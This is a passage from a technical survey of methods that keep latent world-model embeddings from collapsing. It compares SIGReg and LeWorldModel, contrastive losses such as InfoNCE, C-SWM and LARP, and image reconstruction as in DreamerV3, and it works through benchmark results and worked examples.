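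The same method can use other tests for a Gaussian. Replacing T with the squared mean plus the squared difference between the standard deviation and 1 gives a form of VICReg when there are enough directions. Balestriero and LeCun prefer the Epps-Pulley statistic because it needs no sorting, its computation grows only linearly with batch size, and its gradients stay bounded however extreme an embedding is.

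However, SIGReg's gradient is weak close to collapse. For Gaussian embeddings with a small standard deviation s, T/N falls at a rate of about 3.2s as s grows, or about 0.03 at s = 0.01. Bardes and colleagues used a square root to avoid the same weakening. The gradient of the prediction error also shrinks in proportion to s, so whether the embeddings recover depends on SIGReg's weight.

### What finite directions and finite batches leave open

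The Cramér-Wold theorem requires the distributions to match in all directions, but training tests only a finite number, M. Balestriero and LeCun bound the average mismatch in the untested directions by a quantity proportional to M^(−2α/(K−1)), where K is the number of dimensions and α measures the smoothness of the distribution. This guarantee is weak for moderately smooth distributions. With K = 192 and α = 10, doubling M lowers the bound by only 7%.

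Their better argument is that training draws new directions at every step. In their experiments, as few as 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. They also hid the X shape in two dimensions of a 512-dimensional sample that was otherwise Gaussian. Gradient descent on SIGReg with 16 directions per step still found and unfolded it.

With a finite batch, the expected value of T includes a term that is smaller for more concentrated embeddings, so SIGReg slightly rewards shrinking them. For Gaussian embeddings and a batch of N images, the expected value is lowest at a standard deviation of roughly 1 − 1/N, or 0.99 when N is 128. This supports Balestriero and LeCun's view that the bias is harmless.

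Sampling noise is a more serious limit. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined them to a 48-dimensional subspace, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Their SIGReg values were lower than those of any of 1,000 batches drawn from a true Gaussian. Even when the subspace had only 32 dimensions, the test accepted 90% of the batches. Larger batches helped the test detect the missing dimensions, but more directions did not.

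Their explanation is that when r of d dimensions survive and share the total variance equally, the variance of a projection depends on its direction, and these differences between directions have a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). Sampling noise in a batch of N produces differences with a variance of about 2/N, however many directions are used. LeWorldModel uses 192 dimensions and batches of 128. If half of its dimensions vanished, the variance would be 0.010 for the real differences and 0.016 for the noise, so a single batch would hardly reveal the loss.

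Training adds up the gradients of thousands of batches, so a signal that is weak in any single batch can still have an effect. But Das and Chaudhari also measured the effective dimensionality of image encoders during training with SIGReg, and it stayed far below the full number of dimensions throughout. SIGReg clearly prevents complete collapse, but there is no comparable assurance that it prevents partial collapse.

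### LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues train LeWorldModel with two loss terms:

L = L_pred + λ SIGReg(Z)

The model has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It uses 1,024 projections, but changing that number hardly affected planning, so only the weight λ needs tuning. The default λ is 0.1. On PushT, success stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2 and dropped sharply at 0.5. A single weight can be tuned by bisection, whereas Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations of weights for PLDM.

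In each trial, the agent starts from a recorded state and has 50 steps to reach the state that came 25 steps later in the recording. The baselines are PLDM and DINO-WM, which plans with a frozen, pretrained image encoder. The last column gives LeWorldModel's averages over six random seeds, from a later re-evaluation in *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel, re-evaluated |
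|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 96% | 78% | 74% | 84.7% |
| Reacher | 86% | 78% | 79% | 82.7% |
| Cube | 74% | 65% | 86% | 67.3% |
| TwoRoom | 87% | 97% | 100% | 84.3% |

Other groups also got lower figures. With the released model, *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) reports 86.4% on PushT and 69.8% on Cube, and *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports 89.3% and 68.0%. With these figures, the lead over PLDM falls from 18 points to between 7 and 11 on PushT and nearly disappears on Cube, although these groups did not re-run PLDM.

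The choice of trials matters even more than the choice of seeds. In 38% of the sampled Cube trials, the start already counts as a success. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) reports that replacing LeWorldModel's way of sampling trials with a different one lowered success from 71.9% to 32.0% on Cube and from 82.8% to 60.9% on PushT. The rankings in the table are more trustworthy than the percentages.

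The comparison with PLDM also depends on how well PLDM was tuned. Maes and colleagues chose its loss weights on PushT and reused them for the other tasks, and the best combination they report sets the inverse-dynamics weight to zero. Sobal and colleagues had tuned PLDM separately for each environment. The lack of separate tuning could explain part of LeWorldModel's lead on Reacher and Cube, but not on PushT, where the weights were chosen.

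LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents an image by a single vector and its predictor therefore processes about 200 times fewer tokens. SIGReg has little to do with this speed, since PLDM plans about as fast without it.

### TwoRoom and the surplus dimensions

TwoRoom is the simplest of the four tasks and the only one on which LeWorldModel came last. Its state is two numbers, the position of a dot. Maes and colleagues suggest that an encoder has trouble spreading such simple data over a 192-dimensional Gaussian, and that the embedding may become less structured as a result.

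A linear model recovers the position from LeWorldModel's embedding as accurately as from PLDM's, and Maes and colleagues conclude that the cause may lie in the predictor or the planning procedure. The distance used for planning is a plausible cause, and the toy car shows how that distance could fail.

The 18 turntable views at one camera height are equally common. With two sphered coordinates, √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ, a view 20 degrees from the goal is 0.49 away from it, and the opposite view is 2.83 away. With 17 sphered coordinates, the most that 18 views allow, every pair of views is exactly 6 apart. The embedding still identifies each view, and a predictor given the action can predict the embedding perfectly, but the planner can no longer use distance to measure progress toward the goal. Positions in TwoRoom vary continuously, so the effect there would be milder, but giving 192 directions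 equal variance still pushes the embedding toward equal distances.

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy based on this diagnosis. They applied SIGReg separately in 32 fixed, random subspaces of 6 dimensions each, requiring the embedding to be Gaussian only within each subspace. This constrains the embedding much less, placing only 32 × 21 = 672 conditions on a covariance matrix with 18,528 free entries, so the embedding can concentrate its variance in fewer directions.

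Success on TwoRoom rose from 84.3% to 95.0%, and on Cube from 67.3% to 76.3%. The gains on PushT (4.3 points) and Reacher (1.3 points) are within the variation between seeds. The effective rank of the embeddings fell most on TwoRoom and Cube, the two tasks that improved most. The method adds a setting to tune, the number of subspaces, which Zhao and colleagues chose with planning tests (16 on PushT). Even so, the result is good evidence that the full Gaussian was too strict for TwoRoom.

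### Should embeddings be Gaussian at all?

Das and Chaudhari object to the Gaussian target as well as the test. They point out that the worst-case argument covers every possible task, while real tasks have structure and may benefit from uneven embeddings. They also show that an isotropic Gaussian conflicts with the other half of the loss.

In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. In image training, the other loss term pulls together the embeddings of several distorted versions of an image. If these embeddings have length ρ and their directions disagree by an amount D, the image adds ρ²D to the loss. Suppose one image has D = 0.1, another has D = 0.5, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The total is 4 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9 if the clearer image gets the longer embeddings, and 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.1 if the more ambiguous one does. Minimizing the loss therefore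 tends to shorten the embeddings of ambiguous images, which makes length depend on direction. Das and Chaudhari found this pattern even in encoders trained with SIGReg.

To test whether the dependence is useful, they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths and the directions, with or without a third penalty that makes the two independent. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 78.9% accuracy with SIGReg, 80.0% with all three penalties and 81.0% without the independence penalty. A refined version, PolarReg, reached 82.4%.

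The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Das and Chaudhari reject the independence of length and direction, but PolarReg still pushes directions to spread evenly over the sphere and lengths to be distributed as in a Gaussian. They prove that if both conditions hold, the variance in every direction is within 2/√d of 1, so with 256 dimensions it lies between 0.875 and 1.125. Their experiments are on image recognition. In a world model, the same pressure would give short embeddings to states that are hard to predict, and it is unclear whether that would help a planner.

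*SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026) accepts the worst-case approach but reaches a different optimum. Balestriero and LeCun considered only distributions with a density over the whole space, but *SPHERE-JEPA* also allows distributions on curved surfaces such as a sphere, where they can be perfectly uniform. A uniform density has no slope, so it removes the bias that comes from uneven neighbourhoods. The paper proves that the uniform distribution on a sphere is optimal for linear ridge regression, for nearest neighbours and for one kernel method. Over the whole space, the leading term of the worst-case nearest-neighbour error grows without limit for any smooth positive density, including the Gaussian. The Gaussian is therefore the unique optimum only under the original theorem's assumptions.

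Their regulariser scales every embedding to length 1 and then tests random projections as SIGReg does, but it compares them with projections of a uniform distribution on the sphere instead of a Gaussian. In high dimensions the two targets are very similar. The length of a standard Gaussian vector with 192 dimensions averages about 13.8 and varies by about 5%, so the vectors lie close to a sphere.

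The results are mixed, as this similarity would suggest. On ImageNet, in a single training run, the spherical version was 1.8 points better with a linear classifier and no better with nearest neighbours. It was worse on both measures with a smaller network on ImageNet-100 and on a collection of galaxy images, over four runs each. Its clearest gain was in finding matching textures, where mean average precision rose from 0.855 to 0.918. The theoretical case for the sphere is strongest for nearest neighbours, so the losses on that measure weaken that case.

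### What a planner gains from a known distribution

Even if no environment produces Gaussian states, a planner may benefit from knowing the distribution of its embeddings. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) shows how. Suppose one coordinate always has variance 1 and changes from one moment to the next according to z′ = az + noise. The az term has variance a², so the noise must have variance 1 − a², which is 0.02 when a = 0.99 and 0.91 when a = 0.3. In many dimensions, a becomes a matrix A and the noise has covariance I − AAᵀ. Fitting A to recorded sequences therefore shows which directions carry over and which are mostly noise.

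Jang and Ryoo then measure the distance to the goal only in the most predictable directions, without changing the encoder or the predictor. Because planning spans several steps, they restrict A to matrices for which the same directions stay the most predictable over any number of steps. Sphering the embeddings would also justify the covariance formula, but the Gaussian assumption lets them treat the noise as independent of the current embedding.

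The method worked best in navigation. With twice the usual planning horizon, success rose from 60.0% to 96.7% on TwoRoom and from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze. On Reacher and Cube, it was no better than choosing directions at random, and PushT required all the directions. The gain on TwoRoom fits the idea that surplus directions had been distorting the distance.

Jang and Ryoo retrained the TwoRoom model with other regularisers to test whether the benefit depends on the Gaussian target. VISReg targets the same Gaussian with a different statistic, RDMReg targets a sparse distribution without negative values, and stop-gradient prescribes no distribution. The Epps-Pulley column shows how far the embeddings were from a Gaussian, and the last column gives the share of the remaining failures that the new distance removed.

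| Regulariser | Epps-Pulley statistic | Success, ordinary distance | Success, predictable directions | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISReg | 1.52 | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98% |
| SIGReg | 2.83 | 60.0% | 96.7% | 92% |
| RDMReg | 23.80 | 58.0% | 94.7% | 87% |
| Stop-gradient | 42.63 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0% |

Jang and Ryoo interpret the table as showing that the gain depends on how Gaussian the embeddings are. The order of the rows fits this interpretation, but RDMReg got almost the whole benefit with embeddings that were far from Gaussian. The large gap is between the three models with a prescribed distribution and the one without, which suggests that some explicit control over the spread of the embeddings matters more than the Gaussian shape. With one task and 50 trials per model, the differences among the top three rows are too small to settle the question.

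## The case for contrasting each observation with others

A contrastive loss requires observations that don't match to have embeddings some distance apart, which a constant encoder cannot achieve. The loss does not prescribe the embeddings' variances or distribution.

### The margin loss

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, train an encoder on pairs of images labelled similar or dissimilar. If D is the distance between the two embeddings, the loss for a similar pair is

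½D²

and for a dissimilar pair

½ max(0, m − D)²

where m is a fixed margin. They compare the two terms to springs. One kind always pulls similar images together, and the other pushes dissimilar images apart, but only while they are closer than m. Without the dissimilar pairs, they note, the encoder usually collapses to a constant.

The choice of which pairs to label similar determines what the embedding keeps. Hadsell and colleagues used photographs of the NORB toy plane and labelled two as similar if they were one step of the turntable or camera apart, whatever the lighting. The 660 training images gave 10,989 similar pairs and 206,481 dissimilar ones. The embeddings of the held-out images formed the same kind of cylinder that Schüler and colleagues later obtained with a whitening layer, and lighting did not affect an image's position. In another test, Hadsell and colleagues shifted handwritten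 digits sideways by a few pixels. When they labelled pairs by pixel distance, the embeddings split into five clusters, one for each shift. The clusters disappeared once they also labelled shifted copies as similar.

### Why LARP pushes from the true embedding

A world model can build its pairs from recorded actions. For each transition, Hlynsson and colleagues take the predicted next embedding p, the true next embedding z′, and the embedding n of a picture that the agent could not have reached in one action. They scale all embeddings to length 1 and minimise

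L = ‖z′ − p‖ + max(0, 0.2 − ‖z′ − n‖)

The margin of 0.2 is the distance between two unit vectors that differ in direction by 11.5 degrees. A constant encoder with a matching predictor has a loss of 0.2. Suppose the typical prediction error is e, the typical distance to a negative is d, and the encoder multiplies both by a factor s as it crowds its embeddings together. The loss is then roughly es + max(0, 0.2 − ds). If e is smaller than d, the loss is lowest when ds = 0.2, and crowding the embeddings further raises it. Collapse lowers the loss only if predictions are typically further from the true embeddings than the negatives are.

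The hinge could also compare the negative with the prediction, using ‖p − n‖ in place of ‖z′ − n‖. Hlynsson and colleagues reject this version because it rewards wrong predictions. Suppose z′ is at 0 and n is at 0.1 along a short stretch of the sphere. The table gives the loss for three predictions, with plain distances, as in LARP, and with both terms squared.

| Prediction p | Push n from z′ | Push n from p | Push n from z′, squared | Push n from p, squared |
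|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
| −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |

When the hinge uses z′, only the exact prediction minimises the loss, and the encoder has to separate z′ from n to reduce it further. If the hinge uses p instead, a miss of up to 0.1 doesn't increase the loss, because p moves away from n as fast as it moves away from z′. With squared distances, missing by 0.05 halves the loss. LARP's formula uses plain distances, so "rewards" is slightly too strong. By the triangle inequality, no wrong prediction can have a lower loss than the right one, though some have the same loss. The planner searches with p, so these errors would make its plans worse.

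LARP's loss pulls each prediction towards the true embedding but, unlike the 2006 loss, doesn't pull neighbouring views towards each other. It is zero whenever the predictions are exact and every negative is at least 0.2 away, even if a view nine actions from the goal is embedded closer to the goal than a view two actions away. If distance in the embedding reflects the number of actions between views, this must come from the smoothness of the networks.

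### InfoNCE and its floor

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, replace the margin with a multiple-choice question. The model receives a context c, which in a world model is the current embedding and the action, and has to pick the right next observation out of B candidates. The other B − 1 are negatives. A function f gives each candidate a positive score, and the loss, called InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of the right candidate's share of the total:

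L = −ln [ f(x′, c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c) ]

A constant encoder gives all candidates the same embedding and therefore the same score, whatever the predictor does. With B candidates, the right one gets probability 1/B, so the loss is ln B (5.55 for B = 256), no better than guessing at random.

The best scores follow from Bayes' rule. The right candidate comes from the distribution p(x|c) and the negatives from p(x), the distribution of observations in general. The probability that candidate i is the right one is therefore proportional to p(xᵢ|c) times the product of p(xⱼ) over all the others. Dividing by the product over all candidates leaves

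f(x, c) ∝ p(x|c) / p(x)

This density ratio measures how much more likely an observation is after this context than in general. If there are 162 equally common views of one toy car under one lighting, the ratio is 162 for the correct next view and 0 for every other view.

The ratio also determines how low the loss can go. Van den Oord and colleagues show that ln B − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the context and the next observation. If u and v from the earlier example are independent Gaussian features, each contributes −½ ln q to this information, where q is the fraction of its variance that the predictor misses. So u, with q = 0.05, contributes 1.5, and v, with q = 0.6, contributes 0.26. Dropping v cut the plain prediction loss from 0.65 to 0.05, but it would raise the lowest achievable InfoNCE loss by up to 0.26. Unpredictable camera noise contributes no information,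 so encoding it does not help lower the InfoNCE loss. With sphering, an encoder may still keep the noise to fill spare coordinates.

InfoNCE's bound on mutual information is loose when the information exceeds ln B, and *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator. Correcting this inconsistency improved the estimates but not the embeddings learned by self-supervision, so the practical case for InfoNCE doesn't depend on how accurately it estimates mutual information.

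LARP's objection to pushing negatives away from the prediction applies to InfoNCE, which scores the prediction against the negatives. Take unit vectors in a plane, scored by the cosine of the angle between them, with the true next embedding at 0 degrees and a single negative at 90. The loss depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so it is lowest when the prediction is at −45 degrees rather than 0. Adding a second negative at −90 degrees moves the best prediction back to 0. A large and varied set of negatives therefore reduces the bias, but some may remain where the data lie mostly to one side of the true embedding. This remaining bias can accumulate in a planner that feeds each prediction into the next.

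### C-SWM

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, present C-SWM, which divides the embedding into slots, one per object. A graph neural network, which lets every slot influence the others, predicts how each slot changes. Its loss has the same structure as LARP's:

L = d(p, z′) + max(0, 1 − d(n, z′))

where d is the squared distance averaged over the slots and n is the embedding of a random state from the data. C-SWM also pushes the negative from the true embedding. Unlike LARP, it leaves the length of the embeddings free, which Kipf and colleagues found to work better.

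"Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models" tested its model, C-SWM, on held-out scenes of five movable objects on a five-by-five grid. The model predicted ten steps ahead, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the embedding of the true outcome than to that of any other state in a reference set. C-SWM was correct 99.9% of the time, both with flat shapes and with drawings of 3D blocks. An autoencoder-based world model, which learns its embedding by reconstructing images, was correct 6.5% and 4.0% of the time, respectively. On a simulation of three bodies attracting each other, C-SWM's lead was small, 75.5% to 67.9%.

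These results provide only limited evidence about collapse. The version of C-SWM "without contrastive loss", which scored 1.4% on the flat shapes, used pixel reconstruction instead, so its failure is evidence against that kind of reconstruction in these scenes. Removing the object slots also cut C-SWM's score on the flat shapes to only 24.1%. The evaluation may favour C-SWM as well, because picking the right state out of a set resembles the contrastive training task. Kipf and colleagues left planning for future work.

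### Negatives that are too easy

In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) made two of the five objects in the same grids immovable, and C-SWM's accuracy at ten steps on the flat shapes fell from 100% to 12%. The model had learned the positions of the two fixed objects but not those of the three that moved.

This happens because the loss only requires the average squared distance over the five slots to reach 1. The slots of the two fixed objects can meet this requirement alone if each contributes a squared distance of 2.5. The fixed objects have 25 × 24 = 600 possible placements, and random negatives nearly always come from another episode, so the placement alone is usually enough to distinguish an observation from its negatives. The other three slots can then stay constant. This partial collapse makes them perfectly predictable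 but removes exactly the information that the actions control.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026) found the same failure with InfoNCE in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*. In one experiment, actions moved a dot across a background of random noise that stayed fixed within each trajectory but differed between trajectories. When the negatives came from other trajectories, the embedding encoded the noise. As the noise grew stronger, a linear readout of the dot's position became little better than guessing. A second model, trained on films of a real pendulum with added noise, failed in the same way.

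Taking the negatives from the same trajectory removes the shortcut, because every candidate then has the same background. With this change, the readout error in both experiments stayed close to that of an encoder trained directly on the true positions or angles. The same remedy worked for C-SWM, where accuracy rose to 95% on the flat shapes and 74% on the 3D blocks when Biza and colleagues drew half of the negatives from the same episode.

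Van den Oord and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the effect in speech. A linear classifier recognised phones, the basic sounds of speech, with 57.3% accuracy when the negatives came only from other recordings by various speakers. Accuracy was 65.2% when the negatives came only from the same recording, where the speaker's voice doesn't distinguish them from the correct answer.

For the toy cars, the car's identity is such a shortcut. If 256 candidates show nine cars equally often, an encoder that records only the car leaves about 29 candidates tied, and the loss falls from 5.55 to about 3.4. The encoder must also record the viewpoint to reduce the loss further. With a thousand cars, identity alone would usually single out the right candidate. A larger collection of training objects could therefore make this shortcut worse, even though one would expect it to help transfer.

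### What same-episode negatives leave out

Some things that stay fixed within an episode matter for planning. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, study Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled maze. With negatives from other puzzles, the embeddings formed a tight cluster for each wall layout. Their method, CRTR, takes several pairs from each trajectory, so that some of the negatives in a batch come from the same puzzle. In an idealised version, where all negatives share the layout C, the loss bounds

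I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

where X and X₊ are an earlier and a later state and I is mutual information. The subtracted term is the information about the walls, so the encoder gains nothing by recording them. But an agent that doesn't know where the walls are can't predict which moves they will block.

CRTR avoids this problem because Ziarko and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the rules of the puzzle. The embedding supplies only a distance for best-first search, the kind of planner LARP uses. CRTR outperformed existing methods on four of five puzzles, and it could solve a Rubik's Cube from any starting position without search, although with longer solutions. Its positive pairs may explain part of this success. Each pair joins a state to a random later one, with states closer in time more likely to be chosen, so the density ratio tends to fall as states get further apart in time. Distance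 in the embedding therefore tends to reflect the time between states, which a planner needs and which training on pairs of immediate successors doesn't guarantee.

Mixing negatives from the same episode with negatives from other episodes is a compromise, but the proportions have to be tuned. On a varied set of frames from the game Space Invaders, Biza and colleagues found that a larger share of same-episode negatives made the model better at telling apart states within an episode and worse at telling apart states from different episodes. Same-trajectory negatives also don't remove noise that changes over about the length of a trajectory, because it differs between candidates and is still partly predictable. Gulati and Nemenman found their largest errors with this kind of noise, and longer trajectories reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

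### PPGS: a margin for recognising states

Another solution is to leave the layout out of the embedding and show it to the predictor separately. Bagatella, Olšák and colleagues (2021), in *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces*, do this in PPGS, short for Planning from Pixels through Graph Search. Its embeddings have 16 numbers and length 1, and its predictor also receives an image of the current level. The margin loss is

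max(0, 1 − ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² / 0.1²)

so PPGS pushes successive states apart, the very pairs that the 2006 loss pulls together. The reason is its planner, which treats two embeddings less than 0.05 apart as the same state and doesn't explore that state twice. With five actions there are almost ten million sequences of ten moves, but a maze of 15 by 15 squares has at most 225 positions.

Bagatella and colleagues trained PPGS on 400,000 random moves from 1,000 levels and tested it on new levels. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which was trained on 50 million moves.

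| Task | PPGS | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ProcgenMaze (walk through a maze) | 89.7% | 66.7% |
| IceSlider (slide until something blocks the way) | 97.0% | 56.4% |
| DigitJump (jump as many squares as the digit underfoot shows) | 99.0% | 47.5% |

The margin deserves only part of the credit. PPGS also trains an inverse model, which recovers the action from two successive embeddings, and Bagatella and colleagues consider this its main protection against collapse. In the ablations in *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces*, removing the inverse model cut success from 91% to 38% on ProcgenMaze and from 100% to 23% on DigitJump, even though the predictions one step ahead still ranked the right state first every time. Without the image of the level, success was 80% and 34%. (A later method, *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026),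 applies the contrast to the actions themselves.)

### False negatives

An observation labelled a negative can show the same state as the observation it is contrasted with. In the toy experiment, Hlynsson and colleagues could check the true viewpoint. Where that is impossible, they suggest using a picture taken more than two time steps away as the negative, but they acknowledge that this fails when the agent's path crosses itself. For example, if the agent moves the camera up, turns the table, moves the camera down and turns the table back, it sees the starting view again after four steps.

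If the two pictures are identical, the mistake does little harm, because the encoder must give them the same embedding. The pair adds a constant to the loss but no gradient that could separate them. The mistake is harmful when the pictures show the same state but differ in lighting or camera noise. The encoder can then lower the loss by recording the difference, which moves apart two views that the planner should treat as equal.

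Drawing negatives from the same trajectory makes false negatives more likely, because an agent often returns to places it has just visited. For periodic motion, Gulati and Nemenman recommend limiting trajectories to one period. More generally, the most useful negatives for training the encoder resemble the right answer, and these are also the most likely to be false negatives.

### The number of negatives and partial collapse

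A margin loss needs only one negative per example, but most random negatives soon fall outside the margin and stop contributing. If the embeddings are spread evenly around a circle, a random negative falls within LARP's margin of 11.5 degrees about 6% of the time. On a sphere in 16 dimensions, this practically never happens. The loss then barely constrains how the embeddings are arranged, which may be one reason LARP's contrastive version succeeded more often on the training car with 8 dimensions (83%) than with 96 (59%).

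InfoNCE keeps pushing negatives away at any distance, but it needs many candidates to make the task hard. The number of comparisons depends on where the negatives come from. For N trajectories of T frames, Gulati and Nemenman count about TN² comparisons when negatives come from other trajectories and T²N when they come from the same one. With 128 trajectories of 16 frames, that is 262,144 comparisons against 32,768.

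Pushing observations apart also doesn't guarantee that the embedding uses all its dimensions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found that the embeddings of contrastively trained image encoders still lay in a lower-dimensional subspace. One cause the paper identifies is strong distortion of the training images. If the distortions change a feature more than it varies between images, pulling distorted copies of the same image together outweighs pushing different images apart, and the feature shrinks. A world model trained without such distortions may avoid this, though a feature that the predictor mostly gets wrong could shrink for a similar reason.

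The other cause is that training a deep network favours solutions with few dimensions. In a network of two linear layers, the strength of a direction is the product of two weights, a and b, and grows at a rate proportional to a² + b². A direction whose weights both start at 0.1 therefore grows a hundred times more slowly at first than one whose weights both start at 1. If the strong directions are enough to separate the negatives, the gradient that pushes them apart shrinks before the weak directions have grown.

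### How contrast relates to covariance penalties

Contrastive losses, which compare observations, are closely related to covariance penalties, which compare coordinates. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) develops this connection, which is based on an identity. Let the rows of a matrix Z be the embeddings of n observations in d dimensions. The squared entries of ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same sum. ZZᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of embeddings, and ZᵀZ contains the inner product of every pair of coordinates, which is n times their covariance if each coordinate has mean zero.

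A contrastive loss can penalise the squared inner products between different observations, which are the off-diagonal entries of ZZᵀ. VICReg's covariance term penalises the off-diagonal entries of ZᵀZ. If every embedding has length 1 and every coordinate has the same mean square, the diagonals of both matrices are fixed, and the two penalties differ only by the constant n²/d − n. With 256 observations and 64 dimensions, this constant is 768, so removing all correlations between coordinates lowers the contrastive penalty to its minimum of 768. The squared cosine between different observations then averages only 0.012.

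*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) extends a related idea to prediction with actions. It proves that a spectral training objective for such models is equivalent to low-rank factorisation of a matrix recording which observations follow each combination of observation and action. More dimensions approximate the matrix better but increase the error from limited data, and the paper derives bounds on planning performance from this trade-off.

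The identity does not make all the methods used in practice equivalent. InfoNCE gives the most weight to the closest negatives, and a margin loss gives no weight to distant ones, so neither minimises squared inner products exactly. Klindt and colleagues rank methods by how directly they push the embeddings towards a Gaussian, and place InfoNCE below VICReg and LeJEPA because it does so only implicitly.

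PLDM, a covariance method, penalizes low variance over time. This serves the same purpose as drawing negatives from the same trajectory, because features that never change within an episode can't satisfy either objective.

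## The case for reconstructing the image

Training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the embedding prevents collapse without negatives and without a prescribed distribution for the embeddings.

### The reconstruction floor

If the encoder gives every picture o the same embedding, the decoder can output only a single image m. Its mean squared error is

E‖o − m‖² = E‖o − ō‖² + ‖ō − m‖²

where ō is the average picture. The second term vanishes when m = ō. The first is the sum of the variances of all pixels, and no decoder can get below it.

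Suppose the pixel variances add up to 100, and an informative encoder has a reconstruction error of 20 and a prediction error of 0.65. If the reconstruction error has weight α, the total loss is 100α after collapse and 0.65 + 20α for the informative encoder. Collapse has the higher loss for any α above about 0.008.

This floor preserves information, but it doesn't stop the encoder from lowering the prediction error by shrinking its embeddings, because the decoder can scale them back up. Training can also shrink one feature more than another. In the earlier example, the encoder could keep v, the feature that distinguishes the front of the car from the back, at a tenth of the spread of u. The decoder could still recover v, but u would count a hundred times as much in the planner's squared distances.

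### Decoding the prediction

LARP's decoder follows a design by Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun (2015), in *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty*. They wanted the embeddings of successive video frames to lie on a nearly straight line, which constant embeddings would achieve trivially. To rule these out, they extrapolate from two frames to the embedding 2zₜ − zₜ₋₁, decode it, and compare the result with the real next frame. Hlynsson and colleagues replace the extrapolation with a predictor that also receives the action:

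L = ‖enc(o′) − f(enc(o), a)‖² + α‖o′ − D(f(enc(o), a))‖²

Here D is the decoder, which reconstructs the next picture from its predicted embedding. The prediction therefore has to contain enough information to reconstruct the next picture, so the reconstruction error also trains the predictor. Hlynsson and colleagues reject decoding from enc(o′), the next picture's true embedding, because the ability to reconstruct a picture from its own embedding is not in itself useful for planning.

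The two versions differ in how they treat noise. Suppose fresh camera noise adds 5 to the total pixel variance. An encoder can remove up to 5 from the error of D(enc(o′)) by recording the noise in o′. It can't do this when D decodes the prediction, because the noise in the next picture can't be predicted from the current picture and the action. The advantage of decoding the prediction matters little in NORB, where the pictures are fixed photographs and the next one follows exactly from the current one and the action. Hlynsson and colleagues report planning results only for their own version, so they give no experimental evidence that it works better than the alternative.

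Goroshin and colleagues point out that when the future is uncertain, training a decoder with squared error makes it output the average of the possible outcomes, which is blurry. If a small object is equally likely to appear in any of ten separate places, the image with the lowest expected error shows it in all ten at a tenth of its contrast. This image has only 10% less error than one that leaves the object out, so training does little to make the encoder record anything about the object. To address this, they add a few extra variables that select among the outcomes, and fit these to the real next frame during training.

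The decoder also adds computation to training. With the layer sizes that Hlynsson and colleagues list, a decoder for 64-dimensional embeddings has about 7.2 million weights, compared with 6.5 million for the encoder. It applies large filters at high resolution, so it needs about 480 million multiplications per picture, compared with 26 million for the encoder. The planner only compares embeddings, so it doesn't need the decoder after training.

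### The Dreamer line

Reconstruction has been most successful in Dreamer, a series of agents that learn to act inside a latent world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. Its state combines a memory of earlier steps with an embedding of the current image, and a decoder reconstructs the image from this state. The model also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.

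The loss also includes the KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted and actual distributions of the embedding differ. DreamerV3 uses it in two terms, one at full weight to train the predictor and one at a tenth of that weight to make the embeddings easier to predict. The second term pushes towards collapse, and reconstruction opposes it. Hafner and colleagues also switch off both terms whenever the divergence is below 1 nat (1.44 bits), so they don't reward removing more information from an embedding that is already predictable. Because DreamerV3 samples its embeddings from discrete distributions, the encoder can't reduce the divergence by shrinking them.

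DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, whereas PLDM's loss weights varied even within one environment. The tasks included robot control, Atari games and Minecraft, where DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without human data.

Reconstruction is likely this robust partly because it provides so many targets. Each NORB picture gives the decoder 9,216 numbers to match, though many of them are redundant. Picking the right observation out of 256 candidates provides at most 8 bits, and identifying one of four actions provides 2. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) argues against decoders but accepts that this dense signal often stabilises training. In *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026), DreamerV3 scores 14.5% on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, but only 3.2% without reconstruction.

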